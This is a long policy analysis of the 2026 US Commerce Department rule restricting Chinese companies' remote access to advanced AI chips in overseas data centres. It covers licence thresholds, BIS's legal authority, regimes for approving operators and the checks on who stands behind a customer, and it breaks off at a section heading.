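BIS had not published instructions for applying by 26 November, a week into the 90 days, according to regional cloud executives in The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). It also had not announced a licence decision by early December, as far as public reports show. Its main public step in that time was to add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need special licences, on 24 November. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until mid-January and could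 still change the definitions, but companies must comply in the meantime.

### The licence for five countries

Since 19 November, a supplier has also needed a licence to send controlled chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

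The two requirements combine as follows for new shipments of B200s, assuming that the supplier knows who will use them.

| Location | Operator's headquarters | Chips rented to Chinese companies | Section 744.24 licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Japan | 300 | No | No |
| Osaka | Japan | 15,000 | Yes | No |
| Johor | Malaysia | None | No | Yes |
| Johor | United States | None | No | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
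| Johor | United States | 400 | Yes | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| Johor | Malaysia | 400 | Yes | Yes |

BIS chose the five because it considers them to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Trade figures had long been a reason to suspect a problem in Southeast Asia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, far higher than expected for the size of their economies. Much of that hardware was for lawful rental, so the figures alone do not show smuggling.

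More direct evidence comes from a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a system it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained the required permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Under the new rule, BIS could have examined that customer before the rack left. The reason for including Brazil is less clear, since it does not feature in any of the smuggling or rental cases described above.

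When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. A host government can therefore help its data centres get chips by tightening its controls. Malaysia has already said that operators using advanced chips must follow the BIS rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a few licence exceptions remain available, including one for manufacturing.

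The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau has also threatened import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and Entity List designations where countries tolerate evasion. Exports of controlled chips to about 45 countries now need a licence regardless of the user, though the United Arab Emirates has a presumption of approval and no licence requirement for certain approved companies.

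### Design choices

WilmerHale calls the 12 million threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount, or over 1,500 H100s, without a licence as a low-volume order. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old allowance was for buying chips and the new threshold is for renting them.

Doubling the threshold would make no difference to the large deals described so far. The aggregate TPP is about 83 million for INF Tech's racks in Jakarta, 540 million for Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan, and about 1.3 billion for ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia. The lower threshold matters mainly for customers who split their demand. Ten unlinked providers could together supply 3,330 B200s at the present threshold and about 6,660 at twice that.

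A low threshold means paperwork for small providers and more applications for BIS to review. This burden will grow because the threshold is fixed while chips improve. Exceeding it used to take 758 H100s but now takes 334 B200s. BIS would need to raise the threshold from time to time to keep covering the same number of chips, though a fixed threshold limits the absolute amount of computing power that a Chinese company can rent.

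A regulator could instead set a limit for each user, covering everything a corporate group rents from all providers. That would deal with customers splitting their rentals among providers, but no provider can see its competitors' accounts, so every provider would have to report its customers to a central body. A limit for each site is easier to apply because one operator holds most of the information. BIS takes a middle approach, counting users at a site and then adding linked sites. This is workable for a single provider but leaves a gap when a customer uses several.

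Control by destination requires a supplier to check an address and a headquarters, which is much easier than checking what happens inside a data centre. It also lets BIS review buyers before a sale, which helps against smuggling. However, it burdens data centres with no Chinese customers, and buyers can move to an unlisted country. Control by use covers Japan as well as Malaysia, but it depends on suppliers learning the truth about their customers' customers. Using both makes up for some of the weaknesses of each, though a smuggler who sets up in an unlisted country and lies about the customer could still get past both.

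### The case for limiting remote access

The main argument for the rule is that it makes little sense for the United States to refuse to sell a chip to a Chinese company but let the company use the same chip over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as aligning protections on remote access with those on physical shipments. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler made a similar case to Congress for his bill, which the House passed, to extend export controls to the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

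BIS also argues that rented computing power could help to train models that support weapons development, cyber-attacks and disinformation. The renters named in public reports, such as ByteDance and Tencent, are commercial companies, so this argument depends on how easily the Chinese state can use what they develop. The argument about overall capacity has firmer support, because ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the Chinese computing power suitable for training advanced models. This suggests that a well-enforced limit would have a real effect.

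### The case against

Nvidia has long argued that export controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, especially Huawei's, and so reduce American companies' revenue and their influence over the software that AI developers use. In 2025 its co-founder, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. The same reasoning applies to renting, since a Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips continues to write software for them. The argument has some merit in the long run, but it does not fit the recent evidence well. ByteDance and Alibaba would be unlikely to have applied to install 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia if Chinese chips were a ready substitute.

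In November 2026, before the rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. This matches BIS's view of the older control on main users, but meeting the requirement doesn't protect an operator under the new control. A site with 5,000 B200s that rented 49% of them to Chinese companies would be providing about 88 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold. A 49% Chinese share would stay under the threshold only if the site had fewer than about 680 B200s.

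Another objection is that limits harm American innovation. In *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation*, the American Action Forum accepted that earlier bills on remote access and AI systems would probably restrict adversaries, but expected them to limit AI development in the United States too. Those proposals were broader than this rule, which does not cover data centres in the United States.

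A stronger objection to limiting rental, at least for a regulator, is that rented chips stay where the United States and its partners can reach them. An operator in Johor can cut off a Chinese customer, and inspectors can visit the site. Neither is possible once a smuggler has delivered the same chips to Shanghai. Limiting rental could therefore do harm if much of the demand moves to smugglers, which is one reason for BIS to adopt the five-country licence at the same time.

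Host countries bear much of the cost. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. After the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told server makers to pause shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and shares in YTL Power fell by 10.4%. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expected little short-term effect on Malaysian builders, whose clients are mainly American cloud companies, but more difficulty for operators with Chinese customers.

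### What is at stake at A201

The A201 data centre in southern Malaysia shows how much depends on individual decisions. According to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *Nvidia row*, the Singaporean company Bitdeer plans to open it in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers and supply the computing power to a Chinese technology company. The plan was legal at the time of the report.

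Even $200 million would buy about 2,900 B200s at the price of ByteDance's planned hardware in Malaysia. Their aggregate TPP would be about 104 million, nearly nine times the threshold. Bitdeer's suppliers would need a licence because the customer is Chinese. A second requirement would apply because the site is in Malaysia and Bitdeer is not American. The 90-day transition does not help because A201 was not providing any service before the rule. Switching to a Japanese or European customer would remove only the first requirement.

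American officials disagreed about sites like this one while drafting the rule. Some saw them as a way around the ban on sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a less stringent version that would increase government oversight of chip sales to international data centres. Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run, has helped Bitdeer raise money. The New York Times found no evidence that this influenced him, and the Commerce Department says he has complied with his ethics agreements. The Treasury and the National Security Council produced the final rule, but Lutnick's department will review licence applications.

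Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a middle path as more likely than strict enforcement or a transactional approach to China. Case-by-case review allows any of the three. BIS could refuse a licence for A201, grant one with conditions, or let the site open much as Bitdeer planned, without amending section 744.24.

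## Establish the legal power to control remote use

US export law governs the movement of goods, software and technology, but when a company in Shanghai runs a training job on rented servers in Johor, the chips do not move or change owner. To control this use, a regulator needs a legal basis for treating it as something export law covers. BIS claims to have one in the remote-access rule, but several law firms doubt that Congress has given it all the power the rule requires.

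### The cloud guidance

BIS first advised that rented computing capacity was outside the EAR in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about how the rules apply. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies have built their compliance work on that view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

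The advice concerned the service of renting out computing power. BIS could still control the chips themselves, because somebody had to ship them to the data centre. Wiley therefore thinks the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. A provider can still rent a customer in Beijing servers that contain no controlled chips.

BIS could have tried to control the trained weights that a customer receives at the end of a training job, because sending them abroad is a transmission that export law can cover. The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the new rule removes that entry, according to Holland & Knight.

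### How a chip can be "transferred" without moving

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises the government to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology, but not services. Exports and reexports both involve sending something across a border, but an in-country transfer can happen while the item stays where it is, because the Act defines it as "a change in the end-use or end user of the item" within the same foreign country.

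BIS relies on this definition when it treats a data centre that starts renting above the threshold as having "transferred" its chips. How well the argument works depends on what happens to the chips.

| Situation | What changes | Does it fit the Act's definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| A server maker ships 1,000 B200s to a new data centre in Osaka, knowing that a Chinese company will rent them | The chips cross a border | Yes, as an export or reexport |
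| An Osaka provider switches 400 B200s from Japanese customers to a Chinese one | The customer | Probably, as an in-country transfer |
| An Osaka provider goes on renting 400 B200s to the Chinese company that already had them | Nothing | Doubtful |
| A Texas provider switches 400 B200s to a Chinese company | The customer | No, because the chips are not in a foreign country |

For the new shipment, BIS is controlling an export based on its intended use, as it has long done with goods bound for weapons programmes. The rental matters only because it bears on where the chips are going.

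The switch of customers is harder. A critic could argue that the provider's use of the chips hasn't changed, because it rented out computing power before the switch and still does. Apart from the exemption for recommender systems, Section 744.24 mostly does not depend on what the customer computes, but on who the customer is. That makes it look like a control on users, and the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A remote customer uses the chips but never receives them. BIS can reply that the Act does not contain this narrower definition, and that running the chips for a different country's companies is a different use in any ordinary sense. BIS probably has the stronger argument, because Congress chose a definition that doesn't depend on possession.

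It is much less clear what law an existing service breaks if nothing about it changes. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licences due by 17 February 2027 would lift. A renewed contract or a new batch of chips might count as a change of use, but a long-running lease on the same servers does not obviously do so. BIS's threatened penalty, "future export restrictions", avoids some of the difficulty because BIS clearly has the power to restrict later shipments to a provider, even if it cannot make the provider's present service illegal.

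The rule does not cover the Texas provider because the EAR, like the Act, count only transfers within a foreign country as in-country transfers, as the National Law Review explains. The Act also lets the government control Americans' activities anywhere, including services, but only in connection with a short list of concerns. The list covers concerns such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military or intelligence services, but not ordinary commercial model training.

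### The new reading of the 2023 control

BIS claims that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. It bases this on one phrase in section 744.23, which requires a licence to ship controlled chips "for an entity" that is a restricted-country company. Most companies understood this to cover a Chinese buyer or a Chinese subsidiary that would receive the chips. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS writes that the phrase also covers shipments on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that is a data centre's main remote user.

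If INF Tech rented all 32 racks in Jakarta, it was the main user unless the data centre had at least as much other computing power, equivalent to about 5,240 H100s. BIS has not explained whether ordinary servers count towards the total.

BIS's position is defensible. The 2009 advice was about whether a provider needs a licence to rent out computing power, while section 744.23 is about whether a supplier needs one to ship the chips, so the advice and BIS's reading of the section could both be right. The word "for" can also mean "for the benefit of" in ordinary English.

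However, BIS is unlikely to have publicly interpreted the control this way before November 2026. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service. When BIS corrected the rule in 2024, Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) noted that the correction did not discuss whether "further controls" might address customers' access to cloud computing for training large models. Akin evidently thought such controls might come later. If a licence was already necessary whenever a Chinese company was the main user, BIS's red-flag guidance of May 2025 would have been the obvious place to say so.

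Holland & Knight puts BIS's "clarification" in quotation marks and calls it expansive. The National Law Review objects that BIS has made the prohibition retroactive, since renting had appeared lawful for years, at least as BIS enforced the law. The objection is strongest against penalties for past deals. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if that reading would cause "unfair surprise" to those the agency regulates. Courts can also overturn a penalty if the company had no fair warning that its conduct was illegal.

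BIS has invited suppliers to report past breaches. A company that discloses an old deal will usually get more lenient treatment, but it gives BIS a case based on a legal interpretation that a court might reject. A company that stays silent risks harsher treatment if a court accepts that interpretation. The time limit for civil penalties is generally five years, so even shipments from November 2023 will remain open to enforcement until late 2028.

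### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS this power outright. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport and transfer, including through licences and penalties. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the Commerce Department could require a licence for remote use that it determined might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has not passed its version, which has sponsors from both parties.

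Opponents of the remote-access rule can cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the authority to impose it, since BIS lobbied for the bill. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that new chip controls had exposed what many saw as a gap in the agency's authority.

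This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have, because a clear statute is easier to defend. The bill is also broader than the rule. According to Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services without having to find a shipment or a change of use. That would remove the difficulty with existing leases and might also cover data centres in the United States. BIS could have wanted the bill for those reasons while believing it could already control new shipments. Still, the Supreme Court has sometimes counted Congress's failure to pass a bill against an agency that claimed the power the bill would have granted, as it did in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

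The Remote Access Security Act will probably not pass as a separate bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse, but its main idea may survive in another bill. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act has provisions against Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, backs these provisions.

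Lawmakers had not published the final text. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) described a version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, while Eastland reported a ban on sales lasting at least 18 months. The wording matters to BIS because a direct ban in the statute would settle the question only for the chips and customers it covers, whereas a general power to license remote access would support the whole of section 744.24. Neither would necessarily settle whether deals between 2023 and 2026 were legal. Defendants could argue that Congress would not have needed to pass a new prohibition if the old one had covered those deals.

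### What a court challenge would turn on

Companies normally challenge federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from that law's judicial review provisions. A company could still argue that BIS acted beyond its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this argument after BIS put it on the Entity List. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it, holding that such a claim succeeds only if the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and specific prohibition in the statute.

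The remote-access rule would probably survive that test for new shipments and changes of customer, since the Act mentions changes of end use and doesn't prohibit BIS from counting rental as one. The requirement that existing services obtain a licence is less likely to survive.

A company would have a better chance if it waited for BIS to penalise it or for prosecutors to charge it, and then argued that the law did not cover what it did. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have had to decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. In a criminal case, they should also resolve serious doubts about what it means in the defendant's favour. But waiting is risky because the company has to break the rule first.

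The most plausible challengers are suppliers that lose sales and operators that lose customers or chips, because they can show a direct injury. A Chinese renter could also claim to have lost a service, but its injury depends on decisions by its provider and the provider's supplier. Foreign companies operating abroad also have little protection under the US Constitution, which limits their legal arguments. Nvidia and the server makers have the most money at stake, but they have reasons not to sue. They need BIS licences for other business, and Congress is already investigating Nvidia's sales. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider raising concerns with BIS directly, through trade associations or in public comments on the rule.

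### Reaching an operator abroad

The new rule can bind a Malaysian company that rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese customer, even if the company has no office, staff or bank account in the United States and had no part in the original sale. The 2018 Act covers items subject to US jurisdiction whether the person handling them is American or foreign, and a controlled chip remains subject to the EAR however many times it changes hands.

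Most advanced Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS also needs a basis for treating them as American. The foreign direct product rule provides one by extending the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that the version for advanced chips still applies worldwide. Cremean (2026) identifies this rule and the "catch-all" controls on dangerous uses as the two main ways the 2018 Act reaches overseas. BIS applied the same principle in May 2025 when it warned that using Huawei's own AI chips anywhere risked breaching US law.

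Other countries do not always accept US claims of legal authority abroad. In 1982 a Dutch court ordered a Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite a US embargo. The United States had based its claim on the company's American ownership, and its claim is stronger when it controls American technology. But a Malaysian or Japanese court might hold an operator to its contract with a Chinese customer, so operators would be wise to include a right to terminate in their leases.

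BIS can cut off an operator's supply of chips by putting it on the Entity List, without a foreign court's help. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand or needs replacement parts, but less so to one that has all the chips it wants and intends to sell the business in a few years.

BIS can avoid much of the dispute about its powers by regulating chips before they are exported. Nobody seriously doubts that it may refuse to license a shipment, so it may also grant a licence on condition that the operator limits who rents the chips and lets inspectors check. The five-country licence lets BIS set these conditions for most operators in those countries. For chips already abroad, BIS must rely on the more contested parts of the rule.

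## Choose the conditions for approving an operator

When BIS licenses a shipment to a data centre, it can require the operator to secure the chips, report on them and limit who rents them. Judging by public reports, it had not published standard conditions for the five-country licence by early December 2026. But since 2024 it has set terms for supplying controlled chips in four other settings, and a regulator could borrow from any of them. It briefly offered data centres approval in advance, and it attaches conditions to sales of certain chips to China. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) it keeps a list of companies that need no licence. In the five listed countries it exempts American companies if their suppliers report each shipment.

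### Approving a data centre in advance

The Validated End User programme lets BIS approve a foreign buyer once, so suppliers do not need a licence for every shipment. In October 2024 BIS extended it to data centres. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) explained that any site outside the restricted countries could apply. Suppliers could then ship controlled chips to an approved site without a licence if the items, the operator's name and the address all matched the site's entry in the EAR.

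In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS promised a review against "detailed and verifiable criteria". Applicants had to give every name they did business under and a full physical address, not just a post office box. BIS said approval could also depend on assurances from the host government, the operator's agreement to on-site compliance reviews, and commitments to protect the network and software as well as the building. An interagency committee made the decision.

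Approved operators had to send BIS an inventory twice a year, stating when they received each item and how they were using the computing power (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Companies that reexported chips to the site filed their own half-yearly reports of quantity and value. BIS could compare the two sets of reports, and a shortfall in the operator's inventory would be a reason to visit.

An operator could move chips only between its own approved sites and needed separate authorisation from BIS to send them abroad. BIS could withdraw an approval, as it did in 2025 for Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China under the general programme. Operators risked little by applying, because a rejection did not create a new licence requirement or stop them from getting ordinary licences.

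The AI Diffusion Rule added two versions of validated end-user status in January 2025. Universal status, described in *New BIS License Types* (2025), gave a company that owned its data centres' computing capacity a single authorisation for many countries. National status covered one country at a time. BIS dropped both with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

The programme's conditions look thorough, but apparently no operator ever had to meet them. There is no public record that BIS approved a data centre, and an approval would have been easy to see because BIS would have added the site to the EAR by name. The remote-access rule abolished the data centre version of the programme, though the general programme continues, according to the National Law Review (2026).

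### Attaching conditions to sales in China

Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered some chip exports to China case by case. The policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to a user in China or Macau, with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily and AMD's MI325X narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's B200 is too powerful.

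An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' performance. This stops a seller from passing off a faster chip as an H200, but it provides no information about the buyer. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, so the seller has to import them for testing. The chips would presumably face a 25% tariff on arrival, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

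The exporter must also show that the total TPP of a product sent to China will be at most half the total it has shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers have received 100,000 H200s, Chinese customers can receive up to 50,000. The exporter also certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. These conditions protect American supply, but they do not control what happens to a chip after it reaches China.

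The buyer must still describe its physical security and how it screens customers. The exporter must list the intended remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Military users may not have remote access. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise that nobody will pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. None of the other regimes described here restricts where a trained model goes.

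BIS intends to "routinely confirm" the certifications but has not set a timetable. The rule does not require regular reports after delivery, so the list of remote users is accurate only as of the application date. An exporter that cannot certify the conditions faces a presumption of denial. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters using it until they find another.

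### Listing trusted companies in the UAE

The UAE has had more favourable terms since 10 July 2026. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS kept the licence requirement for controlled chips but exempted Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies. The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are approved. It does not extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors.

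BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* lists eight approved American companies, whose subsidiaries also qualify: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also lists two Emirati companies, the AI group G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they must become American companies by then or apply again.

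Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. BIS considers the applicant's ability to comply and its track record, but the list does not set a security standard or require inventories. The US–UAE technology agreement of May 2025 may contain further conditions that neither government has published. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities.

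The list leaves the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so their approvals cover the companies and not particular buildings. BIS could see that Core42 had bought 20,000 chips but could not tell from the list which site held them.

Companies not on the list need a licence, and BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of approval, according to The Legal 500. BIS has also said it will look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati technology investor. The limit on remote access still applies to companies on the list, so a supplier needs a licence if it knows Core42 will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

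### Exempting American companies in return for reports

In the five listed countries, an operator with an American headquarters or parent does not have to prove anything about its security or customers. Its supplier files a monthly report instead. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what the report contains.

| Information in the monthly report | What BIS can learn | What BIS cannot learn |
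|---|---|---|
| Each party, its role, and the headquarters of the parents of the recipient and end user | Which American company is responsible for the chips | Who rents the computing power |
| Ultimate destination, and any end user other than the recipient | Where the shipment should end, and for whom | Whether the chips stay there |
| Control-list category, product name and stock code | The exact model | Which individual servers arrived, since there are no serial numbers |
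| TPP and quantity | How much computing power the supplier delivered | How much is switched on, or still there |
| Date of each export, reexport or transfer | How fast a company is building up its stock | When a server leaves without the supplier's knowledge |

Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. BIS might not hear of a shipment made on 1 December 2026 until 4 January 2027, nearly five weeks later. By then a scheme like the one alleged in the Supermicro case could have moved the servers on to China.

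The reports are more useful as a running total. After a year, BIS would know how many chips each American company should have in Malaysia, and an inspector could compare that number with a count. Without serial numbers, however, the inspector could not tell whether the servers were the ones in the reports or ones the operator had borrowed from another site for the visit.

Law firms also summarise the exemption as applying when the recipient *or* the end user is American, whereas the UAE list requires both to be approved. If BIS reads the exemption that way, an American company could take delivery for a Malaysian user without a licence, although the report would have to name that user.

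The remote-access control also applies to American operators. An American operator in Johor would need a licence to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company, but the monthly reports would not show the rental.

### The four regimes side by side

| Regime | What the operator or supplier must show | Who checks | How often | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre approval (abolished) | The operator's identity, its security and how it uses the chips | An interagency committee, with on-site reviews | Reports every six months | BIS can withdraw approval, so suppliers need licences again |
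| Sales to China | Chip performance, sales volume, customer screening and remote users | An American laboratory tests the chips, and BIS checks the rest | Every shipment for the test, with no timetable for the rest | BIS presumes it will refuse the licence |
| UAE list | Ability to comply and track record | The Secretary of Commerce, with two other officials | Once, unless the approval has an expiry date | The company needs a licence |
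| American headquarters | The location of the headquarters | The supplier, which reports to BIS | Monthly | The supplier needs a licence |

### A 5,000-chip site in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to open a data centre in Johor with 625 eight-chip servers, or 5,000 H200s. The chips have an aggregate TPP of about 79 million, so the company could rent 757 of them, about 15% of the site, to Chinese companies without exceeding the 12 million limit. The company tells BIS that its customers are Southeast Asian businesses.

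In the third month, the operator sells 50 servers to a broker, who ships them to China. It also rents 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, to a Singaporean company that is secretly training a model for a firm in Beijing.

This site would currently need a five-country licence. The table shows what BIS would learn if it applied each regime's conditions there instead. The last row applies only if the operator is American.

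| Conditions applied | The 50 missing servers | The hidden client in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre approval | The next inventory would show the gap, up to six months later, unless the operator lied. A site review might find it. | The report on how customers use the chips might mention the Singaporean company, but probably not its client. |
| Sales to China | Nothing after delivery | The Singaporean company would not be on the list of remote users, because neither it nor its parent is in a listed country. Giving the model to the Beijing firm would be a breach. |
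| UAE list | Nothing routine | Nothing routine |
| American headquarters | The reports would show 5,000 chips delivered, but not that 400 had left. | Nothing, unless the supplier knew the Singaporean company was an end user |

Under all four, the remote-access rule would still require a supplier selling the operator more chips to ask about the operator's customers. That check might reveal the Singaporean company's client, but only if the operator placed another order and knew who the client was.

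The China conditions were written for the buyer's end of a sale. They come closest to dealing with the hidden client because they cover the trained model as well as the chips, but they do not give BIS a way to discover a breach. To discover one, someone has to examine the Singaporean company's own business or what it runs on the chips.

Data centre approval is the only one of the four that would give BIS a regular account of what remained on site. But an operator willing to sell 50 servers would probably also file a false inventory. Inspectors would have to check that the servers worked, because the dummy servers in the Supermicro case were meant to pass an inspection. A false inventory would still help investigators, since it is a second offence and often easier to prove than the sale.

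Reports work much better with honest operators. If this site declared a Chinese customer with 700 chips and later expanded that customer's share to 800, the customer would cross the limit without anyone intending to evade the rule. A half-yearly report would show this, but the list of remote users in a China-style application would not, because the exporter compiles it before the first chip arrives.

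### What the security costs in delay

There is no current public average for how long BIS takes to decide chip licences. The EAR give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for information. Under the UAE list, applicants are promised an answer in 35 days, including the time to notify them. An American operator in Malaysia does not have to wait.

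Waiting for a licence is expensive for an operator that has already paid for its hardware. At about $270,000 each, the 625 servers in Johor would cost roughly $170 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, a 90-day delay costs about $8 million, or 5% of the price, and a 35-day delay costs about $3 million. The operator can reduce this loss by applying for all 5,000 chips at once, because one licence can cover several deliveries. It can also order servers only after the licence arrives, though it would still have to pay for an empty building.

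These figures assume that BIS keeps to its deadlines and reaches a decision, which it did not do for ByteDance and Alibaba. Existing data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, but during the first week BIS published no instructions for applying. If an operator applied on 27 November, the EAR would allow BIS to take until 25 February 2027 to decide, eight days after the operator's deadline for having a licence.

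BIS's estimates of the burden are not much help because they cover only the time needed to fill in forms. BIS expected the China rule to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of work for applicants, or 17 minutes per application. Describing a Chinese buyer's security, screening and remote users would take far longer. For the UAE, it expected about 50 fewer applications and a saving of $950 a year.

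A delay holds up the operator whether or not BIS uses the time, but it improves security only if officials investigate the application. Ninety days would be long enough to visit the Johor building, confirm that it has the power and cooling for 625 servers, and ask where the money came from. Those checks might have exposed a buyer like Megaspeed, whose imports far exceeded its cash.

### Whom each regime favours

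American cloud companies do best overall. They can expand in Malaysia without a licence, and eight American technology companies can do the same in the UAE. A Malaysian competitor ordering the same chips could wait three months and may lose customers as a result. There is a security argument for this treatment, since an American company has staff, assets and a reputation within reach of US prosecutors, which makes penalties easier to enforce and a stronger deterrent.

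The location of an operator's headquarters is still a weak guide to risk. An American operator can rent to a disguised Chinese customer as easily as a Malaysian operator can, and Aivres and Inspur show that an American address does not prove who owns a company. Companies can also move their headquarters. BIS has asked G42 and Core42 to become American companies, and an intermediary might try the same thing to qualify for the exemption in Malaysia.

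The UAE list favours companies with government backing, because BIS has published little about what an ordinary applicant would have to prove. Advance approval was open to operators from many more countries, but it suited large operators that could afford a compliance department and operators whose governments were willing to give assurances.

Under the China rule, a Chinese company can seek case-by-case review to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, where US officials have little access. BIS presumes it will refuse the same purchase for the company's subsidiary in Johor, where inspections are much easier. A policy based only on how well officials could check the chips would favour the Johor purchase.

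### Conditions worth combining

BIS could use the five-country licence to combine the useful parts of these regimes. For the Johor site, it should approve a named building, as the data centre programme did, because an inspector needs an address and an expected number of chips. On the same date each month, the operator should report its inventory with serial numbers, and suppliers should report their deliveries. The operator would have to compile the first inventory anyway when it installed the servers, so later reports would mainly record changes.

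The list of remote users should cover every large customer, wherever its headquarters are. The China rule's list of eight countries would miss the Singaporean company, as would any list limited to companies from restricted countries. The list could reasonably start with customers renting more than 757 H200s, because a hidden Chinese client using that many could break the limit alone. This would still miss a client that split its work among several smaller customers. The ban on passing trained weights to undisclosed users should also apply, because it gives BIS a clear breach to punish when it finds a hidden client.

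Approval should also expire, as G42's does. A year would give the operator time to sign customers without letting it ignore BIS's questions for long. BIS should set the renewal date before the last delivery, because expiry puts more pressure on an operator that wants more chips than on one that has all it needs.

BIS could offer operators that accept these conditions the 35-day timetable it already offers in the UAE. The same reporting requirements should apply to American companies in the five countries. These companies could keep their exemption from waiting, but BIS has no good security reason to know less about their chips than about a Malaysian company's.

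## Find out who stands behind a customer

A list of remote users helps BIS only if somebody has checked who owns each user and whom it works for. BIS cannot check every tenant of every overseas data centre, so the remote-access rule requires chip and server suppliers to collect the information. Suppliers have to get it from the data centres, which hold the customer accounts.

### What suppliers and operators must ask

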